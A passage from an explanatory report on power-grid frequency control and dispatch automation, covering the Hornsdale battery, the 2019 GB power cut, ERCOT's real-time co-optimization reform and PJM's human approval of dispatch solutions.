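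To measure frequency, a controller has to follow the voltage wave over a few cycles of 20 milliseconds each. Following it for longer gives a steadier reading but delays the response. This delay affects grid-following inverters, which rely on a voltage that the network supplies, as Dall'Anese and colleagues explain. They lock on to that wave and feed in current in step with it, so they can react to a change in frequency only after detecting it.

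A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave, much as a spinning generator does. If the rest of the grid slows down, the inverter's wave runs ahead of it, and extra power flows out before any controller has calculated a frequency. The inverter then adjusts its frequency by the same droop rule that governors use. But its electronics can carry only slightly more than their rated current, while a large generator can briefly supply several times its rating.

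### Hornsdale's first year

On 18 December 2017, within weeks of the battery's start, 689 MW of generation failed in New South Wales. AEMO's *Initial operation of the Hornsdale Power Reserve Battery Energy Storage System* (2018) describes the battery's response as fully consistent with its design. The test was mild because frequency stayed above 49.6 Hz, where the curve sets the response at less than a third of the battery's power. AEMO noted that no event had yet required the full response.

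A harder test came on 25 August 2018, when lightning cut the link between Queensland and New South Wales. Queensland had been sending 870 MW south, so frequency rose there and fell elsewhere. Hornsdale was charging at 38 MW. As frequency in South Australia dropped to 49.14 Hz, the battery's response curve required an increase of about 84 MW, enough to switch it from charging to discharging at about 46 MW. AEMO found that the battery helped slow the fall in frequency.

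The battery also helped to cut South Australia off. An emergency scheme monitored the line to Victoria for rapid changes in power flow, and the battery's response was part of a sudden surge of power out of South Australia. Six seconds after Queensland separated, the scheme disconnected South Australia too. It worked as intended, though its designers had not planned for this situation. AEMO warned that larger and faster batteries would make the same outcome more likely unless engineers reviewed the scheme's settings.

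South Australia now had about 170 MW too much power and few rotors to absorb it. Its frequency rose by up to 0.65 Hz per second, more than five times as fast as the large grid's frequency had fallen after losing 870 MW. By the formula above, this implies that the rotors stored only about 6,500 MW·s. Hornsdale switched back to charging and helped hold the peak at 50.46 Hz. A solar farm in the same state also had inverters and the right kind of curve, but its controls took four seconds to act on a frequency reading, so the peak had passed by the time it cut its output.

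Victoria and New South Wales had lost South Australia's exports as well, and their frequency fell below 49 Hz. Relays then disconnected 997 MW of demand, most of it at aluminium smelters.

The slower layers took minutes to catch up. AEMO's AGC still treated the mainland as one grid and relied on the frequency in New South Wales, which was low, so it signalled plants in South Australia to produce more, although the frequency there was too high. It took almost seven minutes to give South Australia its own AGC area, and the dispatch computer kept scheduling exports over the disconnected line until about eight minutes after the separation. In Queensland, several large generators followed their dispatch targets closely, as the market rules required, while the frequency stood at 50.7 Hz. Only devices that measured the local frequency had correct information. AEMO recommended looking into ways to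 automate the reconfiguration, which could take up to 15 minutes.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

About 1.1 million British electricity customers lost power on a Friday afternoon in August 2019. The *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by National Grid ESO, which then operated the grid, reconstructs what happened almost second by second.

| Time after the lightning strike | What happened | Generation lost so far |
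|---|---|---|
| Within about a second | The Hornsea wind farm, a steam turbine at Little Barford and many small generators stop supplying power | 1,481 MW |
| 25 seconds | Automatic response halts the fall at 49.1 Hz | 1,481 MW |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips | 1,691 MW |
| 76 seconds | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz, and relays start disconnecting customers | 1,691 MW |
| 85 seconds | A second gas turbine stops | 1,878 MW |
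| 4 minutes 42 seconds | Frequency is back at 50 Hz | 1,878 MW |

The formula helps to explain the first line. The wind farm and the steam turbine accounted for 981 MW of the loss. About 150 MW of small generators also switched off because the lightning had disturbed the voltage wave, which brought the total to 1,131 MW. Many other small generators had relays that disconnected them if frequency changed by more than 0.125 Hz per second, since such a rapid change can mean that the local network has been cut off from the main grid. The rotors held 210,000 MW·s of energy, so the loss should have made frequency fall by 0.135 Hz per second. That was just enough to trip the relays, which disconnected about 350 MW more.

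Less than six weeks earlier, an undersea cable from Belgium had failed while delivering 1,000 MW. With 201,000 MW·s of energy stored in the rotors, the formula gives 0.124 Hz per second, just below the threshold. Frequency never fell below 49.5 Hz that day. The calculation gives only an average for the whole grid, and frequency will have changed faster in some places.

National Grid ESO had arranged 1,022 MW of response for the first half-minute, because the security standard required it to prepare for a loss of 1,000 MW. Batteries made up 472 MW of the response it called on that afternoon. The automatic services delivered at least 650 MW within ten seconds and 900 MW within half a minute. They stopped the fall in frequency, even though the losses were almost 50% larger than the standard required it to prepare for, but they had no capacity left when the gas turbine tripped.

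The fast services performed unevenly. Enhanced Frequency Response, an early sub-second service supplied by batteries, delivered 94% of its contracted 227 MW. Conventional plants with a duty to respond delivered slightly more than required. A third group, which had won contracts to respond continuously, delivered only 74% of 259 MW.

Sources partly disagree about whether better delivery would have prevented the power cut. National Grid ESO regarded the shortfall as broadly in line with its planning assumptions and emphasised how rare it was for two large plants to fail together. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) concluded that widespread disconnection was avoidable if more of the contracted response had arrived. The operator's figures make this plausible. About 147 MW was missing from the slower response that it could check, which has to last beyond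 the first half-minute. The gas turbine whose loss triggered the power cut had been producing 210 MW.

At 48.8 Hz, relays cut off 931 MW of demand. Distribution companies had decided in advance which districts to disconnect first. Their lists included Newcastle airport, which applied for protected status three days later. Control room staff had begun calling up standby plants within about a minute of the lightning, which eventually added 1,240 MW, but too late to prevent the disconnections. They had more control over reconnection, because distribution companies must wait for the control room's instruction before restoring customers disconnected by the relays. The첫 instruction went out at 16:58, and the last customers had power again at 17:37.

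### Markets for speed

Hornsdale's early results showed that the Australian market did not reward batteries for their speed. AEMO used a slowly changing frequency to assess the services that respond to failures, and the fastest of these services allowed six seconds for a response. A battery that responded in a fraction of a second therefore earned no more per megawatt than a steam plant that just met the limit. Hornsdale had offered the faster response from the start because its public funding had given AEMO's engineers a role in choosing its settings. AEMO doubted that later batteries would do the same without a reason.

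Several grids have since created services that pay for speed.

| Service | When it acts | Full response within |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's very fast services, since October 2023 | frequency leaves the band from 49.85 to 50.15 Hz | 1 second |
| Great Britain's Dynamic Containment, since October 2020 | frequency error exceeds 0.015 Hz, with most of the response beyond 0.2 Hz | 1 second |
| Texas's fast frequency response | frequency falls to 59.85 Hz | 0.25 seconds |

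In the Texan service, the supplier delivers the entire contracted amount once frequency reaches the trigger and must be able to sustain it for 15 minutes. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's grid, bought at most 450 MW of the service in its first years. The service counts towards a larger reserve that ERCOT now clears jointly with energy.

In the British service, a battery's output rises slowly with small frequency deviations and steeply with larger ones. Under National Grid ESO's *Dynamic Containment Guidance Document* (2021), a battery with a 50 MW contract supplies 2.5 MW when frequency is 0.2 Hz low, about 26 MW at 0.35 Hz and the full 50 MW at 0.5 Hz. Small deviations, which occur all the time, therefore use little of its energy. The document also prevents suppliers from responding too fast. They must start responding within half a second of a deviation,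 but National Grid ESO does not expect any change in the first quarter of a second.

The main danger for a battery is running out of energy. The terms require the 50 MW battery to start the day with 12.5 MWh, enough for 15 minutes at full power. If it uses 10 MWh in one half hour, it has to recharge by at least 2.5 MWh per half hour, and it must submit a new schedule at least an hour before the recharging starts. At that minimum pace, a battery that responded to an event within a second is full again three and a half hours after the event. Suppliers of the earlier Enhanced Frequency Response could recharge whenever frequency was inside the deadband, but this harmed the quality of the frequency, so National Grid ESO ruled it out for the larger new service.

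Dynamic Containment started on 1 October 2020 with 139 MW of batteries. Relton's *A milestone moment* recounts that an interconnector delivering 1,000 MW tripped less than 24 hours later, and the batteries responded in under a second. By March 2021 the service had just over 400 MW, only half of what National Grid ESO wanted, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK's new Dynamic Containment grid service market exceeds 400MW* (2021).

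Batteries can now easily supply more fast response than a grid needs, because the grid needs only enough to cover its largest likely failure. Australian batteries, for example, earned nearly all their money from arbitrage by early 2025.

### Who sets the curve

Governors were already responding to frequency without anyone's approval, so the action decision passed from one machine to another, not from people to batteries. People still decide the shape of the curve, how much response to buy and which tests a supplier has to pass.

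Those decisions can matter more than the speed of any single device. In February 2008, Queensland separated from the rest of the Australian grid while exporting 1,091 MW. Frequency in the other states dipped to 49.55 Hz, and no customer lost power. In 2018, another separation caused a smaller loss, 870 MW, but frequency fell further, to 48.95 Hz. AEMO attributes the difference largely to governors. Before the market opened in the late 1990s, many plants responded to frequency as common practice, though no rule required it. On the day of the 2018 separation, conventional spinning machines still supplied 96% of generation, but many owners had widened their governors' deadbands or switched off the response unless the market was paying them for it.

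Rules for the newer services are still changing. The British operator, now called NESO, consulted the industry on ten changes, dropped two, and sent the other eight to the regulator, Ofgem, in May 2026. NESO said in its *Dynamic Response Terms and Conditions Submission* (2026) that the changes would make its fast services more effective. ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026) reports that Ofgem approved six of them, including one that ties a battery's right to provide frequency services to how it declares its availability in the balancing market. Ofgem rejected a scale of penalties for batteries that miss their availability targets. People spent more than seven months deciding on these rules.

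A poor setting can go unnoticed until a disturbance exposes it. In the 2018 separation, four South Australian wind farms with the same turbine model shut down because of a protection setting that AEMO's simulations did not include. The wind was weak, so little power was lost. Two Queensland solar farms disconnected after frequency had stayed above 50.5 Hz for ten minutes. The rules required them to stay connected for at least that long, and someone had apparently set them to disconnect as soon as the ten minutes were up. In Britain a year later, about 60 trains shut down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, although their specification required them to keep running briefly at 48.5 Hz. Half of them needed a technician with a laptop before they could move again.

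On 23 July 2019 a firmware update by Tesla, which helped to run the Hornsdale battery, changed the battery's droop from 1.7% to 3.7%. At 49.5 Hz the battery would now supply 100 × 0.35 / 1.85 = 19 MW instead of 41 MW. It still responded quickly and in the right direction, and its owner kept offering the market the old amount. On 9 October a large power station in Queensland failed, and the battery delivered at most 46% of what its owner had promised. AEMO told the owner about the problem on 12 November, and Tesla corrected the setting two days later.

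By then the battery had failed to provide the promised capacity in 185,738 dispatch instructions, and the owner had not known. Besanko noted that serious failures are rare, which makes it hard to detect when a supplier of this service is falling short. The court imposed a penalty of A$900,000. It accepted that the breach was inadvertent but counted inadequate monitoring against the owner. The owner repaid about A$3.4 million of the A$6.4 million it had received for these services, according to CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services*.

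This was a rule decision, as defined earlier, that nobody knew they were making. An engineer who adjusts a governor usually changes one machine, but a software update can change the response of a whole battery plant, or of every plant that uses the same product, with no visible sign. The AEMO engineers who had helped choose Hornsdale's curve had no part in replacing it.

Wrong or unapproved settings also occur in other kinds of plant. In *Australian Energy Regulator v HWF 1 Pty Ltd* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the neighbouring Hornsdale wind farm had run for four months in 2016 with protection settings that neither the network company nor AEMO had approved in writing. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) also collected A$200,000 in 2021 from CS Energy, a Queensland generating company, for allegedly offering frequency services without making sure it could deliver them.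 The AER later took subsidiaries of AGL, another large generator, to court.

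## Texas: clearing energy and reserves together every five minutes

On 5 December 2025 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, began choosing energy and reserves in a single calculation every five minutes, a method market designers call co-optimization. Until then it had assigned only energy every five minutes and had treated reserves, the capacity paid to stand ready to change output, as settled the day before. The change merged two layers of control without shortening the dispatch interval.

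### Reserves settled the day before

ERCOT buys reserves that respond at different speeds. Regulation follows the AGC signal, responsive reserve stops a sudden fall in frequency, contingency reserve must deliver within ten minutes, and non-spinning reserve within thirty. Under the old design, ERCOT chose energy and reserves together only in the day-ahead market. As Drake explains in *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (2026), a reserve award bound the company selling the reserve rather than a particular plant, so the company's staff chose which plants would hold it. The five-minute dispatch then left that capacity in reserve, however valuable its energy had become.

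When a company could not deliver its reserve, or a congested line cut the reserve off from the places that might need it, operators could open a supplementary market, which took about two hours. ERCOT's *Study of the Operational Improvements and Other Benefits* (2018) counts 391 such markets between December 2010 and January 2018, about one a week. Replacement reserves cost on average $100 per MWh more than they had the day before, but the median difference was $2, so a few very tight hours accounted for most of the extra cost. The extra cost totaled about $11 million over the seven years.

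Operators also watched for when to release reserves to the dispatch computer, and checked whether individual plants could deliver what their owners had promised. Batteries fit the old software poorly because it modelled each one as two devices, a generator that could discharge and a load that could charge, and owners had to submit separate offers for each. The new software treats a battery as one device and accounts for how much energy it has left.

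### The same plants at a lower cost

Suppose units A and B can each produce up to 100 MW, A at $20 per MWh and B at $50. Demand is 110 MW, and the grid needs 30 MW of reserve. Holding reserve costs nothing in itself, but a unit cannot sell a megawatt as energy while holding it in reserve.

| | Output of A | Output of B | Cost of one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fixed on A | 70 MW | 40 MW | $3,400 |
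| Reserve chosen jointly, on B | 100 MW | 10 MW | $2,500 |

Moving the reserve lets A produce 30 MW that B would otherwise have produced at $30 more per megawatt-hour, which saves $900. In general, the computer looks for the outputs p that minimise

Σ (cost of unit i × p_i)

subject to three conditions: the outputs add up to demand, the reserves r_i add up to the requirement, and p_i + r_i never exceeds the capacity of unit i. In the old dispatch the r_i were fixed inputs, and in the new one the computer chooses them along with the outputs. For a given interval, this extra freedom can lower the cost or leave it unchanged but cannot raise it, provided the computer finds the best solution.

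Lower costs do not always lead to lower prices. In both rows of the table, unit B would supply the next megawatt, so the energy price is $50 and consumers pay $5,500. The $900 goes to the owner of A.

The result changes when the old arrangement forces an expensive plant to run. Suppose demand rises to 175 MW and there is a third unit, C, that costs $200 per MWh. With 30 MW of reserve fixed on A, units A and B can supply only 170 MW, so C has to supply the last 5 MW and sets the price for everyone at $200. If C holds the reserve instead, A and B cover all the demand and the price is $50. Production costs fall by $1,650 an hour, while consumers' bills fall by $26,250 an hour. Most of the drop in bills comes out of plant owners' profits.

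### The forecasts

This difference explains why the original case for the reform showed much larger savings for consumers than in production costs. In *Simulation of Real-Time Co-Optimization of Energy and Ancillary Services* (2018), Reedy, who worked for the state's independent market monitor, simulated 2017 with reserves chosen in real time. He estimated that consumers would have paid $1.6 billion less for energy, while plants' production costs would have fallen by only $11.6 million. He also found that congestion costs would have been 26% lower. ERCOT expected to spend $40 million on the new system, and Reedy argued that the production savings alone justified this.

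The replay assumed that companies would make the same offers and run the same plants. Reedy pointed out that owners would run fewer plants if prices fell, so prices would fall less than he had simulated. He also set all reserve offers to zero. ERCOT's *Questions regarding IMM Software to Estimate Benefits of RTC* (2020) explains that he did this because a company takes the risk of its plant breaking down when it sells reserve a day ahead, but not when it sells reserve for the next five minutes.

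ERCOT's later *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025) puts the saving higher, at $2.5–6.4 billion a year. According to Vermillion (2025), in *ERCOT*, the upper end comes from a simulation of June 2023 to May 2024, when the new design could have cut system costs by 19%. That period includes a summer of record demand, when releasing a little reserved capacity could have lowered the price of all the energy sold. In its launch announcement, ERCOT (2025) promised savings of more than $1 billion a year, which fits either estimate, but all of these figures are forecasts.

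### How a shortage gets its price

If unit C is out of the example again and demand stays at 175 MW, the grid needs 205 MW for energy and reserve combined but has only 200 MW. The old dispatch would have been 5 MW short of energy while A held 30 MW in reserve, until an operator released some of it. The new dispatch can use 5 MW of the reserve as energy, but only if someone has specified how bad a 5 MW reserve shortfall is.

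A reserve demand curve supplies that number. If the curve prices the missing megawatts at $500 each, another megawatt of demand costs $50 for B's energy and $500 for the reserve it uses up, so the energy price is $550. A battery whose energy is offered at $400 will run, because that is cheaper than using B and going without the reserve. If the offer is $700, the computer lets the reserve fall short instead.

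In the theory behind the Texan curve, which the economist William Hogan proposed, the price of reserve depends on how likely a power cut is and how much it would cost. ERCOT (2024) describes the calculation, which amounts to

reserve price = V × [1 − Φ((R − M − μ) / σ)]

where V is the assumed value of a megawatt-hour that customers lose in a power cut, R is the present reserve, and M is the minimum the operator wants to keep. The mean μ and standard deviation σ describe how far reserves have fallen short of forecasts in the past, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bracket is the probability that reserves will end up below the minimum. At or below the minimum, the price is V.

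Past data can supply μ and σ, but people choose V and M, and they have also adjusted μ. Texas raised μ by a quarter of σ in 2019 and again in 2020, and in 2022 it raised the minimum, M, from 2,000 MW to 3,000 MW. To see how much this matters, assume errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and keep V at its current $5,000.

| Reserve | Original curve | After the changes to μ | After the higher minimum |
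|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 MW | $114 | $334 | $1,543 |
| 5,000 MW | $7 | $31 | $334 |
| 6,000 MW | $0.16 | $1 | $31 |

The same 5,000 MW of reserve is worth almost fifty times as much in the last column as in the first, although nothing physical has changed. In practice V also changed, falling from $9,000 to $2,000 after the winter storm of 2021 and then rising to $5,000, which partly offset the other changes.

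Before December 2025, ERCOT added the resulting amount to the energy price but did not use it to decide which plants to run. Plants earned more during a shortage, but the software did not compare the value of the shortage with the cost of running other plants. According to Potomac Economics' *ERCOT IMM Monthly Report to PUCT* (2026), the market software no longer calculates a separate amount, because the energy price already includes the value of any shortage. The people who set the curve therefore now influence both which plants run and what they earn.

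### Who drew the new curves

The new system needs a curve for each kind of reserve. In 2019 the chair of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates ERCOT, wrote that the new curves should reproduce the prices of the old one. ERCOT therefore fits a single curve to reserve prices from June 2014 to August 2025 and divides it among the kinds of reserve. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) gives the formula. With V at $5,000, the highest value of a missing megawatt is $5,000 for non-spinning reserve, $5,050 for contingency reserve, $7,051 for responsive reserve and $9,052 for upward regulation. When there is not enough for everything, the computer will tend to cut the slowest reserve first.

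The market monitor proposed this version because an earlier one ranked the services so strictly that the computer could not sensibly trade one off against another. A committee representing generators, retailers, consumers and others approved it unanimously in March 2025. ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Update* (2025) lists a board vote for April and a commission vote for May.

The monitor still objects to the requirement that the curves add up to the old one. It argues that officials adjusted the old curve over the years to secure enough revenue for generators and to protect consumers from extreme costs, so the curve no longer measures what each reserve contributes to reliability. The commission's staff took no side on this. Basaran (2025), in *Staff's response to the 2024 State of the Market Report*, called dropping the requirement a significant policy decision and wanted to see first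 how the new curves performed. The monitor has a point, because the curve looks like an estimate of risk but is partly a decision about how much generators should earn, and the optimizer cannot separate the two.

Duration rules are a less visible choice of the same kind. In July 2025 the commission cut the time a battery must be able to sustain contingency reserve to one hour, but kept the requirement for non-spinning reserve at four hours. A battery with 100 MW of power and 100 MWh of stored energy can therefore offer 100 MW of contingency reserve but only 25 MW of non-spinning reserve. The monitor wanted one hour for both, and the commission told ERCOT to review the four-hour requirement once it had enough data.

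### What changed in the first months

Drake reports that the dispatch computer frequently moved reserves, especially regulation, from the plants that had won them a day ahead to others. Batteries now provide more of the contingency reserve and slightly less of the non-spinning reserve, as expected from the duration rules.

When a company submits an incomplete reserve offer, ERCOT fills the gap with an artificial one, which can be as high as $2,000. The monitor feared that these artificial offers would push up prices, but so far they have not. Collins's April *Commercial Markets Update* (2026), written for ERCOT's board, reports that they won only tiny amounts, at just under $15.

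The evidence on congestion is mixed. Fewer transmission lines reached their limits in December and January than in November. But congestion rent, which measures what those limits cost the market, rose in December to its highest level since April 2025. It rose again in January, according to ERCOT (2026), then fell sharply in February, which Collins attributed to mild weather and ample supply. The two measures are compatible because a few expensive bottlenecks can cost more in total than many cheap ones. Neither measure confirms the 26% saving in Reedy's simulation.

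Energy prices in Texas were lower and less volatile from December 2025 to June 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, according to Yes Energy's *6 Months in Review*, which left out the January 2026 winter storm. The company, which sells market data, took this as proof that co-optimization was working, but the comparison cannot show that, because too much else changed. Battery capacity grew from 8 GW to 14 GW during 2025, as Energy Risk's *Ercot reforms ace winter but Iran conflict and summer pose bigger test* reports, and batteries lower price peaks with or without co-optimization. Leaving out the storm removes a distortion, but also the days when co-optimization could have made the most difference.

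Even the demand figures from before and after the launch are not comparable. Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026) reports that ERCOT stopped counting battery charging as demand on the day of the launch. By the previous October, charging had added 900 to 1,000 MW to the daily average, so an analyst who missed the change would think demand had dropped.

The monitor's annual report for 2025 covers only 27 days of the new system. In August 2026 McDonald (2026), in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, said that shortages had added very little to prices since the launch. They had added very little before it too, averaging $0.02 per MWh over 2025, compared with $7.46 in 2021. The large saving Reedy forecast came mostly from hours when badly placed reserves made energy look scarce. Such hours are rare in a market with so much spare capacity, so the first-year saving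 could be well below the forecast even if the software works perfectly.

A better test would feed the recorded offers and conditions of 2026 into the old dispatch and compare the results with what happened. This would hold weather, fuel prices and batteries constant, but it would still miss how companies changed their offers, which was also the weak point of the 2018 forecast.

### Fewer orders to start plants

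ERCOT listed a reduction in "manual actions and commitments by operators" among the benefits. The commitments are easier to count than the manual actions. If the plants that owners plan to run cannot meet demand or relieve a congested line, ERCOT can order another plant to start, which is called reliability unit commitment. One plant under such an order for one hour counts as one resource-hour.

| Period | Resource-hours |
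|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 202 to 613 a year |
| 2022 | 7,922 |
| 2023 | 2,500 |
| 2024 | about 2,000 |
| 2025 | about 5,300 |
| December 2025 | 130 |
| February 2026 | 0 |

The annual figures come from McDonald, ERCOT's 2024 report and Collins's February *Commercial Markets Update* (2026). December's total was 67% below November's, and two thirds of the hours in that total came before the launch on the 5th. ERCOT (2026) noted that February was the first month in more than two years without any orders.

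Co-optimization can reduce these orders. On 31 May 2016, operators started a gas plant in Houston for three hours to relieve the lines into the city. Other plants already running had about 1,500 MW of suitable capacity, but it was being held as reserve. If the software had been able to move those reserves elsewhere, the running plants could have relieved the lines.

An ERCOT study suggests that such cases are a minority. ERCOT reran 165 start orders from 2016 with the reserves released. In 109 cases the software still recommended the same plants, and in 20 it recommended a different plant that operators could not have put off starting. In 27 cases operators could have waited, and in 9 they would have needed no extra plant. At most 36 of the 165 orders, or 22%, would have disappeared. The study was deliberately cautious, and most orders in 2025 concerned congestion, where moving reserves helps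 most. Still, the drop after the launch is so much larger than 22% that mild weather and new batteries probably explain part of it. Collins adds that companies also began sending ERCOT better data about their plans.

After the 2021 winter storm, ERCOT adopted a policy of running the grid more conservatively, and its start orders rose from hundreds of hours a year to thousands. McDonald considers this excessive. Reserves averaged more than 11,000 MW in 2025, compared with about 5,000 MW between 2016 and 2022. ERCOT replies that this measure counts what batteries could deliver at a given instant, without accounting for how soon they will be empty.

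### The morning of 28 January 2026

Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, gave ERCOT's argument some support. The market worked well for most of the storm, with real-time energy prices mostly below day-ahead prices and reserves at times much cheaper in real time. The difficult hours came on the morning of 28 January, which Woodfin (2026) reconstructed for the board in *System Operations Update*.

The previous evening, batteries had discharged from about 88% of their capacity to 21%. Prices stayed high overnight, so the batteries had recharged to only 44% by 5 a.m. Then demand rose while the wind dropped. Between 5 and 6 a.m., operators ordered six gas or other thermal units, totaling 1,189 MW, to run. At 7:07 a.m. batteries were supplying 4,822 MW, and an hour later they were down to 10% charge. ERCOT found that 27 of them were too low on charge to follow their dispatch targets.

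From 6:00 to 8:35 a.m. the dispatch computer bought less reserve than planned because energy was worth more. At the worst moment it was short 73% of the non-spinning reserve, 19% of the contingency reserve and less than 2% of the responsive reserve. The shortages were largest in the reserves to which the demand curves assign the least value. Under the old design an operator would have had to decide when to release each reserve. This time people had made most of that decision months earlier, when they set the curves, though operators still called up the offline part of the non-spinning reserve by hand at 6:58 a.m.

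The computer could not have prevented the problem, because it considers only the next five minutes. It can decide whether a battery's last megawatt-hours are worth more as energy or as reserve now, but not whether to save them for 7 a.m. The market monitor wants the dispatch to look at least half an hour ahead. ERCOT rejected a similar idea in 2017, estimating that it would cost $20–25 million and bring benefits of less than $200,000 a year. The commission's staff now think the idea is worth reconsidering. But looking half an hour ahead would not have been enough here, since the batteries needed to charge during the night.

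ERCOT is developing a commitment tool that plans battery charging over many hours. Run on data for 28 January, a prototype recommended starting more plants before dawn so that the batteries could charge, and needed less energy from such plants over the whole day. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single morning, which ERCOT chose knowing how it had gone. ERCOT has also begun changing the rules. It wants the trigger for calling up non-spinning reserve to account for battery charge, and it is working on a minimum charge that the dispatch must preserve for the hours ahead.

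### Corrections after the launch

ERCOT had tested the system with market participants since May 2025, including a two-hour trial on 30 October in which the system controlled the real grid. Even so, within days of the launch, Mereness (2025) told the board in *Real-Time Co-optimization Update* that ERCOT had identified five violations of its market rules and was reporting them to the commission.

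In some intervals the optimizer stopped before it had found the cheapest solution, so both the dispatch and the prices were slightly wrong. ERCOT and its software supplier changed the settings to make it more accurate without making it too slow. Drake's list of fixes includes a tighter tolerance, which determines how close to the lowest possible cost a solution must be before the optimizer can stop. In the first example above, a tolerance of 1% would let it stop at about $2,525 instead of $2,500. Each run has only minutes, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed.

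Other errors came from the data. For the first week of February 2026, the day-ahead market calculated some transmission limits from an outdated network model. Throughout that month, the real-time market used old fuel costs to cap the offers of a few plants. ERCOT left the resulting prices in place both times because it could not reconstruct the correct inputs. Reviewing a decision afterwards works as a check only if someone can still determine what the right decision would have been.

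Companies also made mistakes. Grid Status found that the owners of several batteries had entered ramp rates almost 60 times higher than those of any other technology. ERCOT's validation rules should have kept these numbers out of the dispatch.

### Who decides now

| Decision | Before December 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Which plant holds a reserve | The company that sold it | The dispatch computer |
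| How to replace a missing reserve | Operators, through a two-hour market | The dispatch computer, in its next run |
| When to use reserves as energy | Operators, for much of it | The dispatch computer, except for offline reserves |
| Whether to start another plant | Operators, advised by software | Operators, advised by software that can also move reserves |
| What a missing reserve is worth | Regulators and stakeholders | Regulators and stakeholders |

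The first row concerns people outside the control room. A company with many plants used to choose where to keep its reserve, and could move it if one plant had trouble. Now the company submits offers, and ERCOT's computer assigns the reserve to a specific unit. Operators have handed over several action decisions, but nobody has published counts of their smaller manual tasks from before and after the launch, so the start orders remain the main evidence of how much of their work has gone.

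Decisions about the rules, by contrast, have multiplied. In April 2026 ERCOT still had eleven groups of questions to settle with market participants, including the shape of the demand curves, the $2,000 limit on real-time offers and how long a battery must be able to sustain each reserve.

Operators also still approve decisions in the hourly commitment process. Under ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2035* (2026), in force since 1 September 2026, they check the software's results for errors and approve them before ERCOT publishes them. They do not accept every recommendation, and if a plant can start quickly, they usually wait to see whether they still need it an hour later. Accordingly, Skiles and Long (2026) found in *Discussion on Recent Trends in Reliability Unit Commitment (RUC)* that most of the recommendations operators accept are for slower-starting plants.

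## What people in control rooms still decide

Operators in Texas take fewer manual actions now that the dispatch computer can move reserves, but they still approve hourly recommendations for starting plants. Dispatchers at PJM, whose area accounts for about a third of demand on the eastern North American grid, approve output targets every few minutes.

### Approval at PJM

In 2019 PJM's dispatch program started a new run every three minutes and calculated targets for a moment 10 to 14 minutes ahead. Dispatchers entered three different corrections to the demand forecast, which PJM calls load biases, and each run produced one solution for each correction. *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Baizman, 2019) lists about 70 seconds for solving, 20 seconds for displaying the results and 2.5 seconds for approval. The approval time presumably covers only the dispatcher's click, not the time spent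 deciding.

A dispatcher had to approve each solution before anything went to the plants. Nobody could recheck an optimization of that size by hand, so dispatchers used their experience to judge whether the results made sense. They looked for unusually high or low values, checked total generation and the transmission lines at their limits, and treated strange prices as a possible sign of bad input data.

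*Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Josyula, 2019), from PJM's independent market monitor, reports that the program produced 242,076 solutions from January to May 2019 and that dispatchers approved 62,252 of them, or 26%. Most had to go unused because each run produced three solutions. If dispatchers never approved two from the same run, they approved one in about 77% of runs. The counts also imply that dispatchers approved a solution every three and a half minutes on average, somewhat more often than the five minutes that Baizman describes as typical.

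Dispatchers approved 28 of the 2,341 solutions that showed a shortage of reserves, or just over 1%. At the approval rate for all solutions, they would have approved about 600. Part of the gap probably comes from the system's design, since the solution with the highest demand can show a shortage when the other two do not. Dispatchers may also have distrusted the input data. Dispatchers' choices affected payments, because a shortage raises prices only if someone approves a solution that contains it.

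Dispatchers could also influence the result through the load bias, their adjustment to the load forecast. In 2018 it averaged −582 MW, and only 11% of solutions used the forecast unchanged. Random forecast errors should average out, so dispatchers were correcting for something persistent, perhaps a forecast that ran high or plants that produced more than their targets. In a quarter of solutions the bias was −1,000 MW or lower. By June 2020, PJM (2020) recommended keeping the bias between −1,000 and 1,000 MW in normal conditions.

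### What the five-minute reform changed

PJM described its dispatch interval as five minutes, but in practice the interval depended on when a dispatcher approved a new dispatch solution, which set the targets for plants. A separate program calculated prices every five minutes from the latest approved solution. In early 2019, nearly 40% of approved solutions were never used to set prices, so plants were following targets with no matching price.

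PJM planned its reform in three stages. In June 2020 it slowed the automatic runs to one every five minutes. PJM (2020) told FERC that the share of approved solutions that set prices then rose to 90%, from an average of 76% in the first half of the year. In October, FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2020) allowed PJM to apply each price to the interval for which the program had calculated the targets, instead of the interval already under way.

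The last stage included a proposal to let the software approve a solution by itself if no dispatcher approved one within five minutes. This would have made a dispatcher's inaction count as consent, when previously it had meant that consent was withheld.

Rebecca Carroll, PJM's director of dispatch, described the risks in an affidavit attached to the filing. After losing a large plant, PJM has to recover within 15 minutes, so dispatchers may need a new solution immediately. PJM's frequency bias is 1,382 MW per 0.1 Hz, so a failure in another area that lowers the frequency by only 0.02 Hz changes PJM's area control error by 276 MW.

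Carroll also cited a 2016 event in which another balancing area's market software failed and sent plants invalid instructions. Dispatchers there could not override it. The area control error reached −3,227 MW, and frequency fell to 59.83 Hz. She concluded that more automation makes dispatchers more likely to lose track of what the system is doing, and that software should let them step in when something goes wrong.

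The market monitor thought automatic approval was unnecessary for a different reason. It told FERC that the main problem was that PJM gave plants ten minutes to reach a target but sent a new one after five. PJM could fix that while people kept approving solutions.

The final version went live on 1 November 2021. In *5 Minute Dispatch and Pricing Review Long Term SCED Changes*, Baizman (2021) had promised a "much more regimented" approval process with exceptions for reliability, along with new training for dispatchers. Under the tariff section *Real-time Dispatch* (2022), PJM "shall approve" a solution for each five-minute target unless the software fails or an operational reason prevents it. In those cases, the last approved solution stays in force or dispatchers run the system by hand. PJM's manual effective October 2025 (PJM, 2025) keeps this arrangement and does not provide for approval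 by default.

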